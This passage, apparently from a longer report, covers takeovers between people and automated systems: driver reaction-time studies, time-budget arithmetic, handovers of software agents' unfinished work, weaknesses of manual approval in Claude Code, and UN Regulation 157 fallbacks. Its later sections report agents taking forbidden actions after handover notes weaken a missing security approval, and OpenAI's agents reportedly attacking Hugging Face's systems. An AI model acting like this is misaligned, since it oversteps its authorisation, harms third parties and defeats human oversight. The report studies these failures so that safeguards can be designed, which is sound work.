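The original studies left out drivers who never responded, which probably lowered the average of 2.72 seconds. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues say that their results can't establish a safe time budget, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers and the analysis used averages.

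### Unhurried takeovers and real roads

Many takeovers aren't emergencies. When a car is approaching its motorway exit, the driver may have several minutes' notice and can choose when to take over. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested this kind of handover with 26 drivers, who either watched the automation or read a newspaper. Reading made their takeover times longer and more variable. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues) reports that drivers without time pressure took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure, depending on what they were doing.

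*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compares drivers in a simulator with drivers in real traffic. Twelve people drove a Tesla Model S on two English motorways, and 26 others drove in a simulator. In both settings, a voice asked them to resume control or told them that automation was available, at intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. The researchers told everyone to comply only when they felt it was safe.

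| Time to resume control | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

The motorway drivers took over about a third faster than the simulator drivers. Real danger may have made them more alert, but they also had extra driver training and a safety driver beside them. They could take over with the pedals, the wheel or a stalk, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen. The experiment can't separate these causes, so it doesn't justify subtracting a second and a half from every simulator result. In both settings, some drivers took much longer than the median, and these slow takeovers matter more for safety than the median does.

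Eriksson, Banks and Stanton also argue that simulators are a valid way to study transfers because simulator and road times had a correlation of 0.97. But they calculated this after sorting each set of times from fastest to slowest, and any two sorted lists tend to correlate strongly. The figure is evidence that the two distributions have similar shapes, but not that a driver who is slow in the simulator will be slow on the road.

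Trained people who expect failures can respond much faster. The same paper cites a report by Google that its professional test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond to 272 automation failures on public roads. Those drivers were paid to watch the car, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly an owner would respond in everyday driving.

### From the first reaction to competent driving

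A driver can touch the brake within two seconds without knowing what is behind her. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues measured how quickly and how well people reacted.

The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h, told them the system was flawless, and gave them a demanding visual task. Then the vehicle in front swerved, revealing an accident in their lane, and the car requested a takeover either five or seven seconds before it would hit the obstacle. The middle lane was free. The analysis covered 28 of these drivers, plus 13 others who drove the same road manually and got no warning sound.

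| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First braking after the request | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering after the request | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given seven seconds instead of five waited about one second longer before braking, which left them about one more second for the manoeuvre. They still braked and swerved about three times as hard as the manual drivers. The difference in acceleration between the five-second and seven-second groups was not statistically significant.

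Few people in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. If a car had been in the blind spot, they could have caused a second accident even with reaction times that looked good. In the five-second group, three people made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, from the British driverless-car project Venturer, lists an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which drivers responded to the handover signal immediately but braked less effectively than in manual driving.

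Steering can take much longer to recover. Merat, Jamson and colleagues studied this in *Transition to manual* (2014), using a simulated three-lane motorway with gentle bends and a 70 mph speed limit. On one drive, the automation switched off for a minute after every six minutes. On another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. The published results cover 37 people, although the paper's figures for participants and missing data don't add up.

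For about 10 seconds after the switch, drivers made few steering corrections. They then made exaggerated ones for another 10 to 15 seconds, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. Drivers who had been looking away needed 15 to 20 seconds to bring their eyes back to the middle of the road, and their gaze then wandered again.

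Merat and colleagues found steadier control after the regular switch-offs and concluded that people do better when they expect to take over. That is plausible, but by design the irregular switch-offs happened only to people who were looking away, so the experiment can't separate the effect of predictability from that of attention.

The figure of 35 to 40 seconds is the time until the measurements stopped changing, which may not be when drivers returned to their normal steering, because there was no fully manual drive for comparison. Drivers in Lv and colleagues' real-car test steadied their steering in eight seconds or less on average, but they were driving slowly and had help from a motor. Recovery time depends on the speed, the task and the definition of "steady", so designers have to measure it for their own system.

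### Why monitoring makes people worse at taking over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a job because people do it unreliably, then ask a person to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. She pointed out that even a motivated person struggles to pay close attention for more than about half an hour to something that hardly ever changes.

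Bainbridge also argued that people lose manual skills they don't use, yet have to take over when something has gone wrong, which may demand more skill than usual. They also don't know what the process has been doing recently. She noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A driver who has seven seconds to take over from an automated car has no such opportunity.

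In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Their participants did a navigation task with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend decisions. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide. Participants lost less awareness if they had kept a more active part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the change from working on a problem to passively watching a machine solve it.

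In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments on automation in general. As machines took over more of a task, people and machines together did better in normal operation but worse when the automation failed. The losses were most likely when a machine moved from analysing information to choosing actions. An assistant that marks obstacles on the robot operator's screen should therefore harm her awareness less than one that also chooses the path.

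Some researchers doubt that this trade-off is general. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning found no sign of it among professional operators in a nuclear control-room simulator. Several researchers who worked on the 2014 analysis replied that the nuclear experiments had not properly tested the effect. Control-room operators have years of training and work in teams, so they may well stay more aware of the situation than a driver alone in a car.

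Drivers also adjust their attention to some extent. Merat and colleagues describe earlier experiments in their laboratory in which people took up other activities, such as watching a DVD, as the car did more of the driving. They looked at the road more when traffic got denser, but still drove worse when they suddenly had to change lanes around an incident. Zhang and colleagues found that purely mental or listening tasks had no significant effect on takeover time. Such tasks may still leave a driver less aware of her surroundings, which takeover time doesn't measure.

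### Setting a time budget

The stages of a takeover must all fit into the time before harm occurs:

detection + notice + orientation + action + stabilisation ≤ time to harm.

During detection, the machine has to recognise that it needs help. The person then notices the request, works out what is happening and makes her first input. Stabilisation is the time she needs to bring the machine under steady control or to a stop.

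Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) detects a stationary obstacle 300 metres ahead, which it will reach in ten seconds. The software takes one second to conclude that it can't pass, then sends the driver a request to take over, leaving nine seconds. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 75 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.5 seconds at full speed. The driver's time budget is therefore 6.5 seconds from the request to the start of braking.

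Experiments often measure the time budget up to the collision, which makes it look longer than the time the driver has to act. A car travelling at 120 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² has to start braking about 2.1 seconds before it would otherwise reach the obstacle. Drivers in Gold and colleagues' five-second group therefore had only 2.9 seconds to start braking if they wanted to stop, and on average they first braked after 2.06 seconds. A driver who swerves can start somewhat later.

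The designer next needs the distribution of human response times. These usually have a long tail to the right, because nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second but some people take very long. A common model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Take a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. These are illustrative values, though the median is close to the averages in the research. The mean is then

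2.5 × e^(0.5²/2) ≈ 2.8 seconds,

and the time within which a given share of people respond is

2.5 × e^(0.5z),

where z is the matching point on the standard bell curve. For 99 per cent of people z is 2.33, which gives 8 seconds. For 99.9 per cent it is 3.09, which gives 11.7.

| Budget for notice, orientation and first action | People who are too late |
|---|---|
| 2.8 s (the mean) | 40% |
| 5 s | 8.3% |
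| 6.5 s (the example above) | 2.8% |
| 8 s | 1% |
| 10 s | 0.3% |
| 11.7 s | 0.1% |

If the time budget equals the mean takeover time, two people in five will respond too late. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton recommend designing for people between the 5th and 95th percentiles, as furniture makers do for body size. This is better than designing for the average, but it still leaves out the slowest 5 per cent, and a slow takeover can be far more dangerous than badly fitting furniture. If a fleet of cars makes 10,000 requests a day, even an eight-second budget leaves 100 late responses daily.

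Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise suggest that less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver to take over and that ten seconds seems adequate. On this curve, seven seconds is too short for about one person in 50, and ten seconds for about one in 360. Whether those rates are acceptable depends on how often the car issues a takeover request and what it does when the driver doesn't respond.

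The far end of the curve is the least reliable part. If the standard deviation is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the 99.9th percentile rises from 11.7 to 16 seconds, while the median stays the same. The real tail may also be longer than a lognormal one. On the English motorways, the median takeover time was 3.08 seconds, and the middle half of the times spanned 1.16 seconds. A lognormal curve that fits those figures has a 99.9th percentile of about 7.3 seconds, but the slowest of roughly 150 takeovers took 15.4 seconds. That driver may have been waiting for a good moment to take over, as the researchers had asked.

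Some people won't take over, however much time they are given. If one driver in 500 is asleep and doesn't wake up, no time budget can bring the failure rate below 0.2 per cent, so the system needs a fallback for those cases.

Timing each stage separately can also mislead. The average times for notice, orientation and action add up to the average total time, but the sum of their 99th percentiles is usually higher than the 99th percentile of the total, because few people are slow at every stage. Drowsiness is an exception because it can slow every stage. Timing the whole sequence for each person and taking the percentile of those totals is safer.

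When a car hands over control before a difficult bend, most of the time needed is for the driver's steering to stabilise. If that takes 40 seconds at 70 mph, the car has to hand over about 1.25 kilometres before the bend. A camera usually can't detect a bend that far ahead, but a map can show it. The car can therefore allow enough time for a handover planned into the route, but not for one forced by an accident hidden behind the next lorry.

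### What lowers the cost

Earlier notice helps most in urgent cases, but it requires sensors with a longer range or warnings from other vehicles. The machine can also gain time by slowing down while it waits for a response. In the example above, the car is 270 metres from the obstacle when it sends its request. If it immediately brakes at a gentle 2 m/s², it will stop after 225 metres, even if the driver never responds. Friday similarly postponed a meeting while it waited for an answer. But a car that slows down on a motorway endangers the traffic behind it, and if it slows every time it detects a possible obstacle, it will create this danger often.

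Alerts should include a sound or vibration, because a driver watching a film may miss a light on the dashboard. Further refinements seem to make takeovers only slightly faster. Zhang and colleagues found that signals indicating the direction of the danger had almost no effect on takeover time, although these might still help drivers choose the right manoeuvre. They recommend putting more effort into preparing and training drivers than into inventing new alerts.

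Keeping the driver's hands free is an easier improvement. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, compared with 0.29 seconds for a visual task without one. Moving the arms back to the wheel appears to take longer than noticing and understanding the request. Watching a film on a mounted screen is therefore safer than watching it on a phone, and a car could be designed to block automated driving while the driver is holding something.

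Driver monitoring can change behaviour as well as detect inattention. When Merat and colleagues' simulator switched off the automation for drivers who looked away, about half of them had learned to keep their eyes on the road by the third time. But switching off the automation gave drivers control when they were least ready for it. A car could use the monitoring camera to warn distracted drivers first, or to start the handover earlier for them.

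People took over about a second faster the second time than the first. Many published averages therefore understate how long a new owner would take, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition. A driver who has to take over only twice a year will be close to a beginner each time, and takeovers become rarer as the automation improves. Providing regular practice is easier for a delivery company than for a car maker, because the company can have its operators take over parked robots when the queue is empty.

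## Handing over a software agent's unfinished work

A software agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with digital tools such as a browser or a mailbox. A person who takes over from one inherits a half-finished task, without a view of the situation like the one a driver has of the road when taking over a car.

Suppose a user has asked an agent to arrange a work trip. When she stops it, the agent has bought a non-refundable train ticket, submitted a hotel's booking form and e-mailed her host to say when she will arrive. The hotel has not answered yet. The train company's records, the hotel's records, her outbox and the agent's log each hold part of the task's state, and no screen shows all of it.

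Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone, such as e-mailing a customer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates from nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) that only 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible. But if each call independently carried that risk, a task with 100 calls would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one irreversible action. The real chance depends heavily on the task, and is much higher for an agent that answers customers than for one that edits local files. The estimate is also uncertain because Anthropic relied on Claude to classify the actions and could not always tell real ones from tests.

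Nothing physical shows who is in charge either. An agent often works through its user's accounts, so the train company's records may name her whether she or the agent bought the ticket. The agent may also have passed parts of the job to other agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with programming agents. In 48 per cent of the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the main agent delegated at least one task to a subagent. A stop command that reaches only the main agent could leave the subagents running. Each control point still needs exactly one holder, but software has to enforce this, for example by giving the agent its own login, which the user revokes when she takes over.

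### Interruption and takeover

An interruption pauses or stops the agent, while a takeover lets a person do the work instead. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) drew this distinction in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* after examining the interfaces of 22 agent systems. In TS 8200's terms, a person who interrupts may use only the stop control, and the agent can keep all the other control points. In a takeover, the person also engages the controls needed to finish the job.

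Some products and research tools let the user take over from the agent. Feng and colleagues cite OpenAI's browser agent Operator, which let the user take control of the browser, and the research tool Cocoa, which lets the user take over single steps of the agent's plan. Operator also had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as banks and e-mail, where the user had to supervise directly and the agent stopped taking its regular screenshots. Feng and colleagues point out that requiring users to watch does not guarantee that they pay attention.

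Users usually interrupt a software agent for reasons other than taking over its work. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 per cent, users wanted to take the next step themselves, and in another 7 per cent they had received enough help to continue alone. An interrupt function therefore has to let users resume the agent with new instructions as well as stop it.

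Agents are not very good at resuming with new instructions. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested six models on 165 tasks in simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. They gave the agent an incomplete or mistaken request, then sent the missing part when the run had reached about 60 per cent of the length of an uninterrupted one. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55 per cent of the tasks, two smaller Claude models completed 44 and 38 per cent, and three open-weight models completed between 22 and 30 per cent. Most successes came within ten actions of the message, and further actions helped little.

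The extra work was mainly deliberation. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 44 per cent more text on average than in runs without the message, but took almost the same number of actions. Each model also failed between one and five tasks that it had completed without the added requirement. Newer models would probably do better. The messages only supplied information and did not reset anything, so the test doesn't cover cases where a user wants the agent's earlier actions undone.

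### Abort, finish or roll back

When an interruption arrives in the middle of a step, the system has to do something with that step. Feng and colleagues list the main options, which would work out as follows for the trip:

| Choice | What happens | When it is suitable | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort at once | The agent closes the page before the hotel answers | The step is doing harm | Nobody knows whether the booking exists |
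| Finish the step | The agent waits for the hotel's answer, then stops | The step is short and worse half done than done | It may be the step the user wanted to prevent |
| Roll back | The system cancels the room and tries to return the ticket | The steps have a reliable undo | The undo may fail, cost money or destroy good work |

Whether an agent should abort or finish its current step by default depends on the tool it is using. An agent that is deleting the wrong files should abort at once, but one that is moving records between two databases should usually finish the current record, or that record may end up in both databases or neither. The designer can set a default for each tool and give the user a separate emergency stop that always aborts.

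A rollback can restore earlier work exactly only where a system keeps old versions, as version control does for code. Programmers often roll back agents' work. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59 per cent of the code that agents wrote ended up in the version the user saved. Without saved versions, a rollback consists of new actions that try to offset the old ones. If an agent e-mailed a host the wrong arrival time, a second e-mail can correct it, but the host may already have changed her plans. The system should therefore show the user a list of what it is about to undo before it starts.

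An interrupted step is easier to resolve if the software logs each step before it begins and again when it ends. If the log shows that the agent submitted a hotel booking form but never received a response, the user knows to check that booking. Each request can also carry a unique number, so that the hotel's system recognises a repeated request and doesn't book a second room.

### What a successor has to rediscover

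Even after an agent stops cleanly, whoever continues the task has to work out what it did and why. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measures this effort for programming tasks. It defines handoff debt as the extra effort a successor needs because the record of earlier work is missing or insufficient.

They took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, and chose tasks with estimated times of 15 minutes to 4 hours. An agent built on the model Qwen3.6-27B started each one. KC and Budathoki interrupted it after its first change to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. Only 31 of the runs reached the last of these points, so there were 75 + 75 + 31 = 181 handoff points. At each point, they froze the code and gave it to a successor with the original task and one of four views of the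 earlier work:

- the code alone, with no history
- the raw trace, a full log of the first agent's actions and their results
- summary notes, a free-form account that a model wrote from the log
- structured notes, with fixed fields for items such as the changed files, the last test result, remaining doubts and the recommended next action

Three models served as successors, for a total of 181 × 4 × 3 = 2,172 takeover runs. KC and Budathoki counted agent events (the successor's actions and the results its tools returned) and prompt tokens (the total amount of text the model had to read). They used the benchmark's official tests to determine whether the successor had solved the task.

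Any of the three kinds of history made the work shorter. Compared with the code alone, they cut the median number of agent events by 20 to 59 per cent and prompt tokens by 42 to 63 per cent. These are the results when Qwen took over from Qwen:

| View | Tasks solved | Median agent events | Median prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
| Raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
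| Summary notes | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
| Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |

With the raw trace, the successor's first prompt was about 12 times as long as with the code alone. But the successor read half as much in total, because a successor without the history spent many turns inspecting files and repeating tests.

The gains in tasks solved were smaller and less even. The raw trace raised the rate by 6.1 percentage points for Qwen, 6.6 for Gemma and 14.9 for Devstral. Notes raised it by a statistically significant amount only for Devstral, by about 10 percentage points. History helped most after a failed test, where the code alone does not show what failed or why the first agent changed it. At those handover points, Devstral solved 19 per cent of tasks from the code alone and 39 per cent with the raw trace, although this comparison is based on only 31 handover points.

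The overall success rates are inflated because at 61 of the 181 points the first agent's code already passed the tests, and the successor only had to leave it working. These points account for 54 of the 84 tasks that Qwen solved from the code alone. A good record does more to protect finished work than to help a successor complete a task that is too hard. Devstral broke the finished code at 14 of the 61 points when it had no history, but at no more than four with any other view. At the 110 points where the work was simply incomplete, no model solved more than 28 per cent of the tasks with any view.

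Notes can also mislead. KC and Budathoki found that some summaries left out the exact test command or an important warning, and that some successors trusted the first agent's wrong interpretation. Gemma completed slightly fewer of the unfinished tasks with notes than with the code alone. The instructions to every successor therefore described the notes as historical evidence to check against the code. Notes are riskiest when a user has interrupted an agent because it was malfunctioning, since it may have misunderstood its own work. Software can fill in some fields, such as the changed files and the last test result, directly from the logs.

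The saving in effort seems robust. It held up when KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the handoff points three times each, and also in a set of 6,120 runs that included the original 2,172 and in which each of the three models took a turn at starting the tasks. KC and Budathoki did not count the effort of writing the notes.

All the successors in the experiment were models, so the results apply to people only by analogy, and the best format for a person could well be different. The median raw trace added about 80,000 characters to the prompt. At six characters per word and 240 words per minute, a person would need almost an hour to read it, compared with two minutes for either kind of notes. A person may also know the project well, which none of the models did.

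### Recording what is already done

A successor may also repeat something that has already been done. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested this and other parts of a takeover in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, using 1,039 tasks and six receiving models. In 300 of the tasks, the receiver has to find the code relevant to a problem after another agent has taken ten steps. In the other 739, which are synthetic, it has to continue a conversation, a series of tool operations, or a progress report on programming work.

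The main comparison used two handover messages of equal length. One contained the most recent part of the transcript. The other, called structured state, listed the relevant facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. Structured state helped all six models find the relevant code, because it kept 93 per cent of the relevant file locations the first agent had seen, while the recent transcript kept 13 per cent.

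For the 739 continuation tasks, Li and colleagues scored each answer against a list of 8 to 17 requirements. GPT-5.4 did best:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Summary in prose | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| Recent transcript | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Structured state | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, from the answer key | 98.3% | 85.3% |

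Even with the full history, GPT-5.4 missed at least one requirement in 42 per cent of tasks. Since it had all the information, much of the difficulty must lie in working out the current state from a long record. A person with a complete log would face the same problem.

Structured state is less clearly better than the table suggests. It raised the share of fully correct tasks for all six models but lowered the average score of one, Kimi K2. When Li and colleagues also required the receiver to report the order's status correctly, five of the six models did worse with structured state than with the recent transcript, though only one of those drops was clearly distinguishable from chance. GPT-5.4 ranked first, but it had also written and screened the candidate tasks, which may have helped it.

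Some receivers repeated work that the record marked as done. In 19 tasks, both messages showed that the first agent had already updated a customer's address. Receivers given structured state repeated the update in 2 of 114 runs, and those given the recent transcript never did. The error was rare and harmless here, but repeating a payment would do harm. A payment system that rejects repeated request numbers protects against this better than a note marked "paid".

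### Requirements that turn into suggestions

If an agent stopped because it lacked permission to continue, the handover has to preserve that restriction. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied how such restrictions get lost. In one example, a company wants to send a document to a supplier, and a reviewing agent notes that the required security approval is missing. The handover note describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't get in the way of the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

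Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 such episodes with six model configurations. In every episode, the reviewer had correctly identified the obstacle and nobody had since granted permission, so any change came from the handover. They then varied how the finding reached the agent that had to act:

| Handover | Restriction weakened or lost | Agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| The finding in full | 0% | 0% |
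| Summary that keeps fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| The finding as a change to an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| The open approval left to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Several rounds of summarising | 97.2% | 31.9% |

When the approval was left to the next agent, each agent could treat it as somebody else's job. This arrangement led to the largest number of forbidden actions, although repeated summarising damaged more notes.

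Sun and colleagues tested how to fix the problem by giving each of 64 handover notes to two executing models. The agents recognised the restriction in 6 per cent of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85 per cent. The researchers then added four items to each note: an explicit stop, the missing condition, who could resolve it, and what the agent could safely do meanwhile. Recognition rose to 99 per cent and forbidden actions fell to zero. When only the explicit stop was left out, 7 per cent of runs still ended in a forbidden action, whereas leaving out any one of the other items led to no forbidden actions.

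Telling the agent to check for authorisation worked almost as well, cutting forbidden actions to 1.6 per cent. But it didn't correct the notes, so the next reader would get the same misleading account. A person who sees "approval to follow" and a button marked "send" may make the same mistake.

These rates probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. The tasks were synthetic, the handovers were designed to put pressure on the restriction, and the executing agents were told to treat the note as authoritative and ignore mere caveats. The experiment is still a good reason to keep restrictions in a separate field that summarization cannot change. Having the sending tool check for the approval would be safer still.

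### How closely people watch

People correct agents far more often after a step than during it. Baumann and colleagues divided their sessions into turns, each made up of a user's message and the agent's work in response. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns, but objected to its output in 45.7 per cent, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. The developers in this sample had chosen to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical.

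People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. The share of sessions in which the user let the agent act without any manual approval also rose, from about 20 per cent among newer users to over 40 per cent by users' 750th session. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which go wrong more often. The interruption rate also doesn't show how many harmful actions users missed.

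Manual approval is a weak safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission requests for single actions, although they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. In an experiment, the company paid 1,053 testers to do programming work with an agent and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

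Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the check in this experiment, even though a check that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. The developer Simon Willison agrees that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that this one would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

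In August 2026, Anthropic began to make the automated check the default. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This transfer of control is difficult for the user, who may not have looked at the session for an hour and must now judge actions like those the check has just refused. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that passing a decision to a person who lacks the context, time or expertise to make it is ineffective. Since users scrutinise plans much more closely than single commands, the system could present the blocked actions with the plan they belong to.

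None of these functions helps until somebody notices that an agent needs stopping. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents probably attacked Hugging Face's systems on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered their likely role on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

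## Planning for a transfer that fails

Even when someone notices a problem in time, the transfer can fail because the receiver doesn't answer, the link drops or the record of control is wrong. Every system therefore needs a fallback, which is what it does on its own when a transfer fails.

### Six failures and their signs

For the grocery robot, a designer might plan for these failures:

| Failure | What it looks like | How to detect it | Fallback |
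|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | The request stays open | A timer that starts with the request | Try a second operator, then stop |
| Lost link | Commands and video cease | A regular signal in each direction, with several missing in a row counting as a loss | Brake without waiting for a command |
| Each side believes the other has control | The robot moves but nobody steers it | The recorded holder has sent no valid command | Stop and require a fresh engagement |
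| Stale information | The video looks normal but is seconds old | A number on every video frame, which each command repeats | Refuse the command and slow down |
| Receiver present but unable | She accepts, but her inputs are late or erratic | Cameras, a short test, a check of her first commands | Keep control in the software if it still works, otherwise stop |
| Too many requests at once | Answers come later and later | The length of the queue and the rate of new requests | Send out no more robots and park those that can park |

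The regular signal distinguishes the first two failures, which would otherwise both look like silence. Suppose the link carries ten signals a second and loses 5 per cent of them at random. If the robot stops after three missing signals in a row, it will stop needlessly about four times an hour. If it waits for five, it will stop needlessly about once in 94 hours, and it will travel only 30 centimetres further before it reacts to a real loss of the link. Radio links often lose signals in bursts, for example behind a lorry, so the designer has to measure the bursts before choosing how many missing signals should stop the robot.

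If a robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and its video arrives two seconds late, the robot is three metres past the position its operator sees. If each command includes the number of the video frame on her screen when she sends it, the robot can compare that number with its current frame number and reject any steering command based on video more than, say, half a second old. This works even if the robot's clock and the operator's clock disagree. Stop commands should normally be exempt from this check.

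The hardest failure to detect is when the operator thinks the software has control while the software is leaving control to her, because every component may be working. A single record of who holds each control point prevents two holders, but it can't show whether the operator knows that she has control. On a straight pavement, an operator who sends no steering commands may be satisfied with the robot's course or may think the software is steering. The robot can detect the difference only if it regularly requires a signal from her, such as pressure on a switch.

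### The fallback in Regulation 157

The most detailed public rules for a failed handover cover cars that keep to their lane by themselves on motorway-type roads. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) calls the takeover request a "transition demand" and the fallback a "minimum risk manoeuvre". If the driver never responds, the sequence runs as follows:

| Time after the request | What the car must do |
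|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a visual signal with a sound or vibration, suspend films and other activities on its displays, and keep driving |
| By 4 seconds | Escalate the warning and, if the car is moving, include a signal the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin the minimum risk manoeuvre: switch on the hazard lights and slow down, aiming not to exceed 4 m/s² |
| At standstill | Switch the system off, leave the hazard lights on and stay put until someone moves the car manually |

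After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once. Until the car stops, the driver can end the sequence by taking over. Once the manoeuvre is complete, she can't switch the automation back on until she restarts the engine.

Some handovers are predictable, such as the one at the car's motorway exit. For these, the car must send the request early enough to stop before that point without the driver's help. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the rules allow, it covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so it must send the request at least 524 metres ahead. At 60 km/h, 201 metres would be enough.

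The system must keep driving during the ten seconds it waits for the driver to respond, and it must be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which it operates. In Gold and colleagues' simulator, by contrast, a driver who did nothing for seven seconds hit the obstacle. With a working fallback of the kind in Regulation 157, a late response causes an inconvenience rather than a crash.

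The regulation also covers a driver who is in her seat but unable to drive. The car must treat her as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, have each shown within the last 30 seconds that she is available. Once it does, it warns her, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it sends a transition demand. If she falls asleep just after the last sign, and the car waits ten seconds after the demand, it can travel for 55 seconds, or two kilometres at 130 km/h, before it starts to brake. The rules set an earliest time for the manoeuvre to start but no latest time. Such a long delay is acceptable only if the car can handle whatever it meets in the meantime.

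Two further provisions reduce confusion over who has control. First, braking switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the steering wheel. If she brakes firmly enough without holding it, the system starts a transition demand but keeps steering. This would have prevented the accidental takeovers that Perry and Ammari's driver caused by tapping his brake. Second, when the system switches off, it must not pass control to a lesser function that keeps the car moving or steering continuously, because the driver might mistake that function for the full system.

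These rules come from the regulation's 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023. The amendments also raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre. *UN Regulation No. 157*, a page on the vehicle-rule tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, lists a sixth supplement to the series as under consideration.

### The newer UN rules

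In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave participating countries six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027.

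According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new regulation relies more on the maker's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with a pass mark. This suits vehicles that have no driver to wait ten seconds for, but it leaves more to the judgement of the maker and the approval authority.

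The fallback has a new name too, "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". According to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the requirements specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it should get there or where it should stop. The vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, which could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space.

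In April 2026, the engineering association SAE commented that the draft required no report when a vehicle reached the mitigated condition but stopped in an unsafe place, and that it did not define an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). If that gap remains, a maker could record a stop on a blind bend as a successful fallback.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Stopping keeps a machine from driving into something, but it can create other dangers, as with the robot parked on a level crossing. Stopping in a smoke-filled tunnel, for example, would leave passengers in a place they need to get out of. Regulation 157 therefore requires the car to choose the stopping place that reduces risk as much as possible in the circumstances. How much it can reduce the risk depends partly on what the car can do.

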